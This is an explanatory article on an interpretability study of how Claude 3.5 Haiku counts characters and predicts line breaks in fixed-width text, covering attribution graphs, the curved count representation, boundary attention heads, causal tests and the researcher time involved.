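# What it costs to explain one simple behavior of a production language model, and how far the explanation carries

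## The linebreaking task and the tools used to study it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would help explain known safety problems in language models and perhaps anticipate new ones.

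That hope concerns whole models, but much of the detailed work covers single skills, some of them very small. In October 2025, seven researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a long paper on how one of those models decides where to end a line of text. How much effort it would take to explain everything else the model does depends on how much of the work researchers would have to repeat for the next skill. It also depends on what they count as an explanation, since people use that word for both small and large achievements.

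### Wrapping text at a width that nobody states

The linebreaking task is to predict a newline at the right place in text wrapped to a fixed width, where the text never states the width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, illustrated it with the opening sentence of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped so that no line runs past 40 characters. The first two lines come out like this:

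```
Four score and seven years ago our
fathers brought forth on this continent,
```

The first line holds 34 characters. A space and the word "fathers" would bring it to 42, so the line ends at "our". The second line fills all 40 characters. The fourth line ends at 37, because adding a space and "men" would bring it to 41.

The character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the current token (roughly, the current word). The line width is the maximum number of characters a line may hold, and the characters remaining are the width minus the count. At the end of the first line above, the count is 34 and the width is 40, so 6 characters remain.

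People do this by eye, but a language model cannot see the page. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and passes each one to the model as an integer. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in the version of the paper they archived under the same title, where they print a row of integers, beginning 3, 42, 18, 56, under the readable text. Counting the integers does not give the length of the line, because tokens vary in length. A token in this model averages about 4.5 characters, but many are much longer or shorter, and some have no width at all, such as a marker that capitalizes the first letter of the next token. The model has to learn the length of each token from its training data.

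The model also has to infer the line width. Each newline gives a lower bound, because the words on the line fitted, and an upper bound, because the next word did not. In the Gettysburg example, a careful reader can infer from the first line that the width is between 34 and 41. The second line narrows it to 40 or 41, and only the fourth determines that it is 40. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how closely the model follows this ideal inference, but they found that by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width they tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

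The model also has to predict the next word before it can determine whether it fits. The study's main example is a pair of prompts (texts given to the model) with an implied line width of 50 characters. Both end on an unfinished line that describes a chemical element by its atomic number and breaks off after 42 characters, at "also called". To predict what comes next, the model has to identify the element as well as count characters. If the atomic number is 50, the element is tin, which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters. If it is 13, the element is aluminum, which would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline.

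Gurnee and colleagues chose the task partly because it is ordinary. Source code, email archives and court rulings are full of fixed-width text, and even tiny models can learn to wrap it. They cite Michaud and colleagues, who sorted the skills of a model with 70 million parameters into clusters and found newline prediction among the top 400. The task is also convenient for experiments because a script can produce any amount of wrapped text at any width, with the correct answer known in advance. Few behaviors that matter for safety have such clear correct answers, so linebreaking is probably one of the easier behaviors to study.

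### The model

The model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) described it as Anthropic's lightweight production model, meaning one deployed to customers rather than a small model trained for research. The linebreaking study appeared on 21 October 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a web publication for this kind of work. The archival version followed on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026.

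Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku a month later, on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to a retired model fail, and the page acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. The model's successors are far stronger. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 40.6%, according to the company announcement quoted by Willison (2024), while Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives 73.3% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 followed on 7 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. It scored 72.4% on a test of computer use, against 15.7% for Haiku 4.5, in company figures carried by The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. These changes don't make the 2025 findings wrong, but any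 claim that the findings hold for a current model needs separate evidence.

### Inside a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, the stream starts with information about only that word. After a couple of layers, it also carries an estimate that the line is 42 characters long.

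Layers come in two types. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) process what is already at a position. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Elhage and colleagues showed that the work of a head splits cleanly in two. Leaving out some scaling, and writing $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

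$$h_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j\right).$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK part, which sets the weights $A_{ij}$ that determine how much position $i$ draws on each position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV part, which determines what the head copies once those weights are fixed. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The QK part makes certain heads attend back to "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, and the OV part then copies "Sally" forward as the prediction.

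### Features, graphs and tests

A single neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, to rewrite the model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. A good feature tends to be active for one recognizable property, and a researcher labels it by reading the texts that activate it. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two features that were active on "called" in the aluminum prompt responded to position in the line, one at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at roughly 45 to 65.

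An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary failed to capture. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has strength $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of the source times the weight connecting the two. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so software prunes it. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, often leaving hundreds, and loses about 20% of the behavior explained.

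To make the result readable, researchers group features that play the same role into a supernode. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so all that mattered was that the word starts with D, and the researchers put the three features into one supernode. They do this grouping by hand. They tried automatic clustering, but no version covered the groupings they needed.

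The standard example of a finished graph comes from Lindsey and colleagues. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". One path in the graph runs from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", and another runs more directly from Dallas to Austin.

A known limitation of these graphs is that the basic method takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what the heads copied but not why they attended where they did. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier, not why the heads attended to it. Linebreaking depends heavily on attention because the model has to compare the current line with earlier ones, and Gurnee and colleagues used an extended method that also attributes the QK part of attention to features.

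To build a probe, the researcher picks a quantity, such as the character count, and trains a simple regression or classifier to read it off the activations. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 of Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The representation that Gurnee and colleagues went on to find is a curve, and they warn against concluding from the probe's success that the model stores the count as a position along a straight line. A probe shows that information is present, but not what form it takes or whether the model uses it.

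For that, researchers interfere with the computation. Ablation removes part of an activation. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the small part of the residual stream that carries the character count, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Patching replaces part of an activation with its counterpart from another case. At the end of the aluminum prompt they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for some other count $c$:

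$$a_{\text{patched}}=a_{\text{original}}-\mu_{\text{original}}+\mu_{c}.$$

The model's choice between a newline and "aluminum" changed with $c$, even though the text stayed the same. In a similar experiment with a prompt about Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such results are the best evidence that a proposed step is real, but they test only the step the researcher thought to disturb.

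### Three meanings of "explaining a behavior"

The most modest claim is a trace, an account of how the model got from one particular prompt to one particular output. An attribution graph provides this, and Gurnee and colleagues call theirs a kind of execution trace. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their published cases as successes picked from a larger set.

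A mechanism is a description that holds over all inputs of a kind. For linebreaking, it has to cover any prose at any constant width, so Gurnee and colleagues stripped the newlines from a varied body of prose and rewrapped it at 28 different widths. They then studied how features and heads behave across the whole set. Going from a trace to a mechanism is harder than it may seem, because different features can do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. A trace may be enough to explain why a model gave one bad answer, but predicting its answers to untried prompts requires at least a mechanism.

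A full account would cover every component involved, leaving nothing in the error nodes and setting aside no special cases. Elhage and colleagues had this programmer's standard in mind, and they pursued it in toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Nobody in this line of work claims to have a full account of a production model. Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits only a partial description. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, still left a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

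In the linebreaking study, Gurnee and colleagues start from a trace and work out a mechanism. They acknowledge that this is far from a full account, and list several questions about where to put a newline that they did not study: how the model allows for uncertainty in its own count, how it combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, what it does when the width changes partway through a document, and how it handles a next word that spans several tokens or could plausibly be one of several words of different lengths.

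## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to break a line

In the aluminum prompt, a newline is correct because the next word is one character too long for the line. The line has 42 characters and a limit of 50, so 8 remain, and a space plus "aluminum" takes 9. A space plus "tin" would fit, since it takes only 4.

Gurnee and colleagues found four quantities in the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and worked out how the model computes one from another: the number of characters in the current line, the line width, the characters remaining and the length of the next word. Attention heads in the first two layers add up token lengths. Later heads compare the total with the line width, and features near the end of the model compare the remaining space with the length of the predicted word. They found this sequence by reading an attribution graph, after a first attempt with probes and patching alone had failed.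 Much of their explanation concerns the shape in which the model stores the counts, because that shape lets an attention head compare them.

### Adding up the token lengths

The computation starts with the embedding, the vector that the model assigns to each token before the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages lay roughly on a circle and also moved back and forth along a third direction. They also found features in layer 0, the first layer, that respond to short, medium and long tokens. These features overlap, and some common tokens activate none of them.

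An attention head cannot simply add these lengths together. Its attention weights always sum to 1, so it computes an average over the tokens it attends to, and the average token length is not the length of the line. The study describes a simple way around this, in which the head puts its unused attention on the newline. Suppose a head gives each token since the newline a weight of 0.05 and gives the newline the remaining weight. From each token it copies a vector proportional to the token's length, and from the newline it copies nothing. On the unfinished aluminum line, the output then has size 0.05 × 42 = 2.1, however the tokenizer splits those 42 characters. This works for lines of up to 20 tokens, because 20 weights of 0.05 use all of the head's attention.

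The heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimate the length of the line more roughly. At the start of a line, each head attends only to the newline, and after a few tokens it starts spreading its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. While a head attends to the newline, its output corresponds to a short line. Once its attention has left the newline completely, the line must be at least a certain number of tokens long, and the output corresponds to that number multiplied by the average token length. The head then adjusts this estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

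Gurnee and colleagues work through one head, L0H1, in detail. For about the first 4 tokens of a line, it attends to the newline, promoting counts of 5 to 20 characters and suppressing counts of 30 to 80. After that it spreads its attention over the previous 4 to 8 tokens. When it no longer attends to the newline, it defaults to a count of about 40, or roughly 8 tokens of 5 characters each. It shifts its output toward counts of 10 to 35 if the tokens are shorter than 4 characters, and toward higher counts if they have 5 characters or more. The unfinished aluminum line has seven words and a comma. If each is one token, the line has 8 tokens, and the default of 40 is already close to the true count of 42.

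Other heads switch away from the newline at different points, so each gives information about a different stretch of the line. The average output of each layer 0 head lies almost on a straight ray, but because each output changes over its own stretch, their sum traces a bent path. Estimating the count from the summed outputs of the five most important layer 0 heads gave an $R^2$ of 0.93. The layer 1 heads work similarly but can also use the first estimate, and with 11 heads from the two layers the $R^2$ rose to 0.97. The analysis leaves out the MLP layers because the attention heads affected the count about four times as much. Even without them, this was the most complicated mechanism in the study.

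### The curve that holds the count

To see what these heads produce, the researchers averaged the layer 2 residual stream over all tokens with the same character count, which gave one vector for each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. Within those six dimensions, the points lie in order along a twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three directions and has a more complicated shape in the other three. A curve like this, along which a continuous quantity varies, is called a feature manifold.

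Ten features cover the curve. Each is active over one range of counts, and at most counts two neighboring features are active together, so their relative strengths indicate where on the curve a token lies. The features distinguish 10 characters from 15 better than 110 from 115 because their ranges get wider as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular location. Sparse dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the division into ranges probably reflects the model rather than how one dictionary was trained.

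The ten features alone reconstructed the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near each feature, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of nearly the same thing. The researchers started their search from the features, but the next step of the computation is much easier to follow using the curve.

The 95% figure applies to averages, and single tokens are noisier. Probes trained after layer 1 to identify the exact count had a root mean square error of 5 characters, which is large for a decision that can depend on one character. The representation becomes sharper over the next few layers, which should reduce the error, but the study does not explain how the model handles the remaining uncertainty.

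### Comparing the count with the width

The model represents the line width in much the same way. Some features activate only on newlines and respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. The heads that compute this are partly different from those that count along the current line, probably because the trick of leaving unused attention on the previous newline must be modified somewhat when the current token is itself a newline.

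The model stores the line width at earlier newlines and the current line's character count at the current token, so it needs attention heads to compare them. These heads, called boundary heads, attend from the current token to an earlier newline when the count is slightly below the width.

A simplified example shows how a head can do this. Place the counts from 1 to 150 at equal steps around a circle, so that each character takes up 360/150 = 2.4 degrees, and place the widths on the same circle. The vector for the number $n$ is

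$$u(n)=\left(\cos(2.4^\circ n),\ \sin(2.4^\circ n)\right).$$

At the end of the aluminum prompt, the count of 42 is at 100.8° and the width of 50 is at 120°. The QK part of a head can multiply the count vector by a fixed matrix before taking its inner product with the width vector. Let that matrix be $R_5$, a rotation by 5 places, or 12°. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so for a count $c$, a width $w$ and $r=w-c$ characters remaining, the head's score is

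$$\left(R_5\,u(c)\right)\cdot u(w)=\cos\left(2.4^\circ(c+5-w)\right)=\cos\left(2.4^\circ(5-r)\right).$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when 5 characters remain. It depends only on the difference between width and count, so the same rotation works for a count of 45 on a 50-character line and a count of 115 on a 120-character line. In the aluminum prompt, the rotation moves the count to 112.8°, which is 7.2° short of the width, and the score is 0.992.

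The circle simplifies the model's curve, which spaces the counts unevenly and has two separate ends, so 1 and 150 are not neighbors. But the rotation is visible in the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues trained one probe for each count and one for each width, then compared their directions. In the residual stream, the probe for each count is most similar to the probe for the equal width, but their cosine similarity is at most about 0.25. After the probes pass through the QK matrices of a boundary head, each count best matches a slightly larger width, and the similarity is close to 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

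A one-dimensional encoding could not support this comparison. If the model stored the count and the width as positions along a line, a linear map could only scale or shift them, and the head's score would be a product such as $c\times w$. For a fixed width, that product keeps rising with the count, so it has no peak when a few characters remain. It also gives the same score, 2,100, to a count of 42 at width 50, where 8 characters remain, and a count of 21 at width 100, where 79 remain.

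A one-dimensional encoding would also have to separate neighboring counts by some minimum step to keep them distinguishable above the noise, so the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such differences in length badly, partly because they rescale vectors before each layer processes them. Vectors on a curve that stays at about the same distance from the center can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

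One rotation can't distinguish some counts, because the score falls equally on both sides of its peak. In the circle example, 2 and 8 characters remaining both give a score of 0.992, although "tin" fits only when 8 remain. A second head that rotates the count by 15 places separates the two cases, as the following calculation for a width of 50 shows.

| Characters remaining | Character count | Score, rotated by 5 | Score, rotated by 15 | Count × width |
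|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.978 | 0.809 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 48 | 0.992 | 0.855 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 45 | 1.000 | 0.914 | 2,250 |
| 8 | 42 | 0.992 | 0.957 | 2,100 |
| 15 | 35 | 0.914 | 1.000 | 1,750 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.809 | 1,000 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku has several boundary heads that work together. The study examines three in the same layer, each with a different offset. The first produces similar outputs at 5 and 17 characters remaining. The second varies most between 10 and 20 characters, and the third between 5 and 15, so the sum of all three distinguishes values across the whole range. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but the sum forms a curve in two dimensions, which capture 92% of the variation in the characters remaining. Other layers contain similar sets of about three heads. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist,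 which is some evidence that the geometric description captures how the computation works.

### Ringing

The model's count curve occupies six dimensions, although a circle needs only two. The extra dimensions make the peak narrower. In the table, the score hardly changes between 5 and 8 characters remaining, and a faster drop would make it easier for a head to distinguish the right newline.

One way to achieve this is to add a second circle, on which the counts go around twice. Take a vector of five numbers, with one constant, two coordinates for the first circle and two for the second. With suitable scaling, the similarity between two counts that are $d$ characters apart is

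$$s(d)=\frac{1+2\cos(2.4^\circ d)+2\cos(4.8^\circ d)}{5}.$$

For counts 25 characters apart, this gives a similarity of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the single circle. The similarity reaches zero at 30 characters, drops to about −0.25 at 45, and climbs back to 0.2 at 75. A grid showing the similarity of every pair of counts therefore has a bright diagonal with fainter stripes on either side. Gurnee and colleagues found such stripes when they compared the average activations, the probes and the feature directions. They call the pattern ringing, a signal-processing term for oscillation around a sharp peak.

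Ringing results from having few dimensions. With 150 dimensions, a model could make each count similar to its neighbors and unrelated to all the others, but with five or six it can only combine a few slow waves. If they form a narrow peak in one place, their sum also rises and falls elsewhere. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of the curves that models form for sequences such as months and years, in which the slow waves produce the overall loop or arc and the faster ones add ripples to it.

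This wave structure also lets the rotation work in more than two dimensions. To move every count along by 5 places, a head can rotate the first circle by 12° and the second by 24°, and the two rotations together are still one linear map. Most highly curved shapes have no linear map that slides them along themselves. The model's curve is close to a combination of waves, which account for at most 10% less of its variation than the same number of best possible directions.

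Because of the stripes, a boundary head also gives slightly raised scores to some widths far from the right one. This has little effect because the attention softmax exponentiates the scores, so most of the attention goes to the highest one.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate a family of features that respond to the approaching end of the line. These features respond the same way whether the next word is "tin" or "aluminum". The word comes from a separate part of the computation, which identifies the element from its atomic number and activates a "say aluminum" feature.

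The two paths meet in a late feature that is active when the next word would run past the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call this a break predictor. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, it influences the output more than any other feature does, and its two strongest inputs are the "say aluminum" feature and a boundary feature. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features suppress the newline when the next word just fits. Some break predictors also lower the probability of long tokens in general, which makes sense because any word added to the line has to be short enough to fit.

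The researchers averaged the activations at about 90% of the model's depth for each number of characters remaining, $i$, and for each length of the next token, $j$. The two sets of averages lie at nearly right angles to each other, so each pair $(i, j)$ has its own position, and a plane can separate the pairs where the token fits ($j\le i$) from those where it does not. If both quantities ran along the same direction, 8 characters remaining and a token of 9 would give the same sum as 9 remaining and a token of 8, although only the first case calls for a newline. The pair for "aluminum" is (8, 9), just on the newline side, and the pair for "tin" is (8, 4), where the token fits.

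On real data, this plane separated positions that need a newline from those that don't with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen newline position gets a higher score than a randomly chosen position of the other kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is good for a classifier with only three dimensions, but it still makes many errors. Some occur because the classifier is so simple, and others because the researchers labeled each position using the actual next word, which the model sometimes guesses wrong.

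Claude 3.5 Haiku does not appear to use a more general method, in which a model would take the probability of every word too long for the line and move it to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the two distributions were quite different.

The position of a newline also helps the model predict the next word. If a line ends with 8 characters unused, the next word must have at least 8 letters, because a shorter one would have fitted after a space. The study found a family of features that track how much room was left before the line break. They look like ordinary newline features to anyone who only skims the texts that activate them.

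### Causal tests

Much of the evidence so far shows only that the information is present in the model. The ablation and patching experiments mentioned earlier are evidence that the model uses it. Removing the count mainly damaged newline predictions, and substituting another count changed the model's choice in the aluminum prompt.

The researchers ablated the directions that carry the count in a single early layer and, for comparison, removed the same number of random directions. This kind of test can mislead, because the ablation also destroys any unrelated information those directions carry. The researchers think this is less of a risk here, since the count is active on almost every token and other information is therefore unlikely to share its directions.

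In the patching experiment, the researchers substituted the new count in three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called". They set the count for "also" 6 lower than the count for "called" to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the count curve was enough to change the decision. Tests on the two dimensions that hold the number of characters remaining gave similar results. Removing those dimensions mainly affected newlines, and substituting another value changed the decision. These experiments support the claim that the model uses both quantities. They are weaker evidence for the rotation in the boundary heads. The main evidence for that is the pattern in the weights.

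Gurnee and colleagues also used their knowledge of the counting heads to construct "visual illusions", inputs meant to make the model miscount. They found that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend instead to the string "@@" in a git diff, a listing of changes to source code. There, "@@" is a delimiter, and it can make sense to start the count from it. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, disrupted the newline prediction even though the line's length stayed the same. The heads attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous newline.

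They then tried 180 different two-character strings in the same positions, half of which repeated a single character. The original prompt gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this probability moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of those were related to code or used as delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew the counting heads' attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. The illusion also worked when a prompt directly asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, regardless of the order of the answers.

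This is useful evidence because the researchers used the internal mechanism to find an unusual failure that they probably wouldn't have found by trying ordinary prompts. But programming symbols may also cause the failure by making the passage look like source code, where lines often end for reasons other than width. The correlation with attention makes miscounting the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out that the change of context contributes.

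### The parts that remain unexplained

The study explains the behavior in the second of the three senses, by describing a mechanism. The attribution graph traces one prompt, but the count curve, the boundary heads and the separating plane apply to prose at any constant line width in the range the researchers tested. There is also some evidence that the mechanism exists in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) reports count curves in several open models, and *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports similarly aligned curves for position and target length in another.

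The boundary heads use a line width, but Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model derives one from several earlier lines. They suggest that it might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. The aluminum prompt can't distinguish between these. Its two complete lines have 49 and 47 characters, so either rule gives a width of at most 49, which is too narrow for "aluminum". But the actual width could be anything from 49 to 52, since adding "the" from the start of the second line would have brought the first to 53 characters. At 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit, so a newline probability below 1 is reasonable here.

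The researchers interpret the size of a token's activation within the count's six dimensions as a measure of the model's confidence in its count. They did not study whether later steps use that confidence, for instance by making a newline less likely when the count is uncertain.

The count curve may also leave out something that matters for accuracy. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and removing the curve's three main directions sharply increased linebreaking errors. Fine-tuning copies of the model reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6 with one method and 7.3 with another. But transferring only the improved curve from either copy into the original model reduced the error to 12.9 at best. In that model, at least, the curve is necessary for good linebreaking, but most of the improvement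 from fine-tuning came from changes elsewhere.

The account of the final decision is also incomplete. The separating plane uses only the length of the next token, but many words span several tokens, and punctuation needs room too. For example, "aluminum" takes up 9 characters with its preceding space and 10 with a final period. Gurnee and colleagues think the model must have other machinery for these cases but could not identify it. They also have no geometric description of the step that identifies element 13 as aluminum, which they explained using features alone.

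The mechanism also depends on a constant line width, and the study does not cover special cases in text-formatting code, such as a LaTeX footnote command or a Markdown link.

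## Where the researchers' time goes

Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation runs from the lengths of single tokens to a decision about the newline, but the researchers did not study it in that order. They started by guessing, then found an entry point near the middle, where the model compares the count with the width. Gurnee and colleagues describe the early work chronologically and the rest by topic, so the order of events is clear up to the discovery of the boundary heads and less certain after that.

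Some steps needed only computer time, some needed patient reading, and others needed someone to have the right idea. Faster computers do little to shorten the last kind.

### Guessing without a graph

Gurnee and colleagues began with only probes and patching, partly to test how useful features were. They made little progress, and later explained why. They had not yet separated the line width from the character count, so they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. They also did not expect the model to store the line width only on newline tokens. In the aluminum prompt, for example, the width is not stored at the word "called". Finally, their first probes read a quantity off a single direction, but the model stores the count on a curve.

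The computer did the probing, but researchers had to judge what to probe for. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the difficulties of guessing and testing multiply, because every guess needs its own test. They add that a computer can settle some details by trying every possibility. For example, a script can train the same probe at every combination of 30 layers and 40 token positions, 1,200 places in all, without supervision. That would have shown where to look for the line width, but only after someone had thought of line width as a separate quantity. A script probing for the mixed quantity would not have found a clean representation of it in any of the 1,200 places.

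More testing might not have exposed the wrong form either, because even a probe that reads the character count from a single direction fits almost perfectly.

### What the graph supplied

The researchers then computed an attribution graph, in which several arrows ran from features on the previous newline to features that predict a newline. To find the features most responsible for the attention, they used the extended method, which also explains which tokens attention heads attend to. The top feature on the newline responded to a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the top feature on the current token responded to a count of 35 to 50 characters. From this they learned that there were two separate quantities and where the model stores each one, which they had failed to guess. They also noticed that several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which made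 them suspect a curve.

Producing a graph takes computation, and Ameisen and colleagues report that the amount grows in proportion to the number of active features. Their dictionaries have on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a 50-token prompt would have about 5,000. Even after pruning, a graph often has tens of thousands of arrows.

Someone then has to read the graph and label its features. Features that respond to a particular word, or that promote a particular next word, are easy to label. Features in the middle layers take longer, because the researcher may have to look at the texts that activate them, the words they promote and the other features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable. The researcher also has to set aside many uninteresting features. In a graph for an addition problem,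 Lindsey and colleagues found many features that represent only the fact that the text is about numbers. These features are necessary, but they don't explain how the model gets the answer.

### Telling the newline features apart

Even with the graph, Gurnee and colleagues did not understand what they had found. They saw dozens of features related to newlines and wrapped text, but could not tell them apart by reading the example texts, because people don't count characters while skimming. A feature for character counts of 35 to 55 and another for counts of 45 to 65 both look like features for the middle of a line.

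They solved this with synthetic text. They had wrapped the prose themselves, so they knew the exact character count at every token. They could average each feature's activation at each count and look for features whose average rose and fell smoothly. Ten of the 10 million features in the dictionary did. The two features just mentioned are easy to tell apart in such data, because only the first is active at 40 characters, both are active at 50, and only the second is active at 60.

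Some differences between features appear only when the data are sorted by two quantities at once. The researchers show three features that are all active between about 20 and 45 characters and would look much the same in a plot of activation against character count alone. One responds at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line.

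Writing a script to wrap text and average activations is routine, but choosing what to sort by takes judgment. If the researchers had sorted by the number of tokens since the newline, a feature for 40 characters would have shown a blurred peak near the ninth token, because tokens vary in length.

Ameisen and colleagues used a similar method for addition. They plotted each feature's activity on every two-digit addition problem, and within that set the plot describes the feature completely. In both cases a script could generate the inputs and label them correctly. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that better automatic labels, combined with AI agents that do some of the investigation, would speed up this step, especially for behaviors whose correct answers are harder to check.

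### Geometry and attention heads

Once the researchers had the right features, they did much of the geometric analysis with standard tools. Averaging the residual stream at each count, running principal component analysis, and training 150 probes for the count and 150 for the width all take little human effort. Knowing which of many possible comparisons to make was harder.

The boundary heads are an example. The attribution graph pointed to one attention head that activates the features for the approaching end of the line. A computer can pass both sets of probes through that head's QK matrices in moments, but nobody would think to do this without first suspecting that the count and the width lie on two curves that the head compares. The other heads were easier to find because the researchers already expected them from the geometry. They trained another set of probes for the number of characters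 remaining, up to 40, and used them to measure each head's contribution.

The heads that add up token lengths took more work. The researchers started from the heads' combined output and worked backward to the token embeddings. For individual heads, they measured how attention changed with the number of tokens since the newline and with the length of each token, and calculated how a token of each length would raise or lower each possible count. A computer could repeat these measurements for each head, but a person had to work out from them how five heads in one layer, and more in the next, divide up the counting.

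Some of the work went beyond linebreaking. To explain the ringing in the count curve, the researchers simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbors and repelling the rest. They also derived the same pattern mathematically from combinations of waves. These results help explain why a model might store any quantity on a rippled curve, but someone who only wanted to know how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines could have skipped this work. The total time spent on the study is not known, but it includes time spent on this more general theory.

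Gurnee and colleagues describe the geometric approach as "expensive in researcher time". They consider it straightforward for known continuous variables but hard to do correctly for concepts that are harder to put on a scale. They also call their search an existence proof more than a general recipe. Linebreaking was a favorable case because a character count is easy to define and a script can compute it. The approach would probably take longer for a quantity that is harder to measure.

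### Designing the tests

The validation experiments mostly ran on computers, but the researchers designed them using what they had already learned. In the aluminum prompt, they patched the count on "also" as well as "called" because the attribution graph showed counting features on both words. Someone who patched only "called", the last word, might have got a weaker effect and concluded that the model hardly used the count.

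To find the visual illusions, someone had to look at what the counting heads did in a wider range of texts and notice their odd response to "@@". A script could then insert other strings into the prompt and record the results.

Good tests also have to be done in the right order. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interfering with them, so that they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Validation therefore adds time after researchers have read the graph.

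### Hours for one prompt

The published figures for human time cover reading attribution graphs. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits the method shows takes a few hours of human effort, even on prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can pick out key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within 1 to 2 hours. These times apply when the method works and the person already knows the software, which they describe as fairly complex and slow to master. Validation can take more time.

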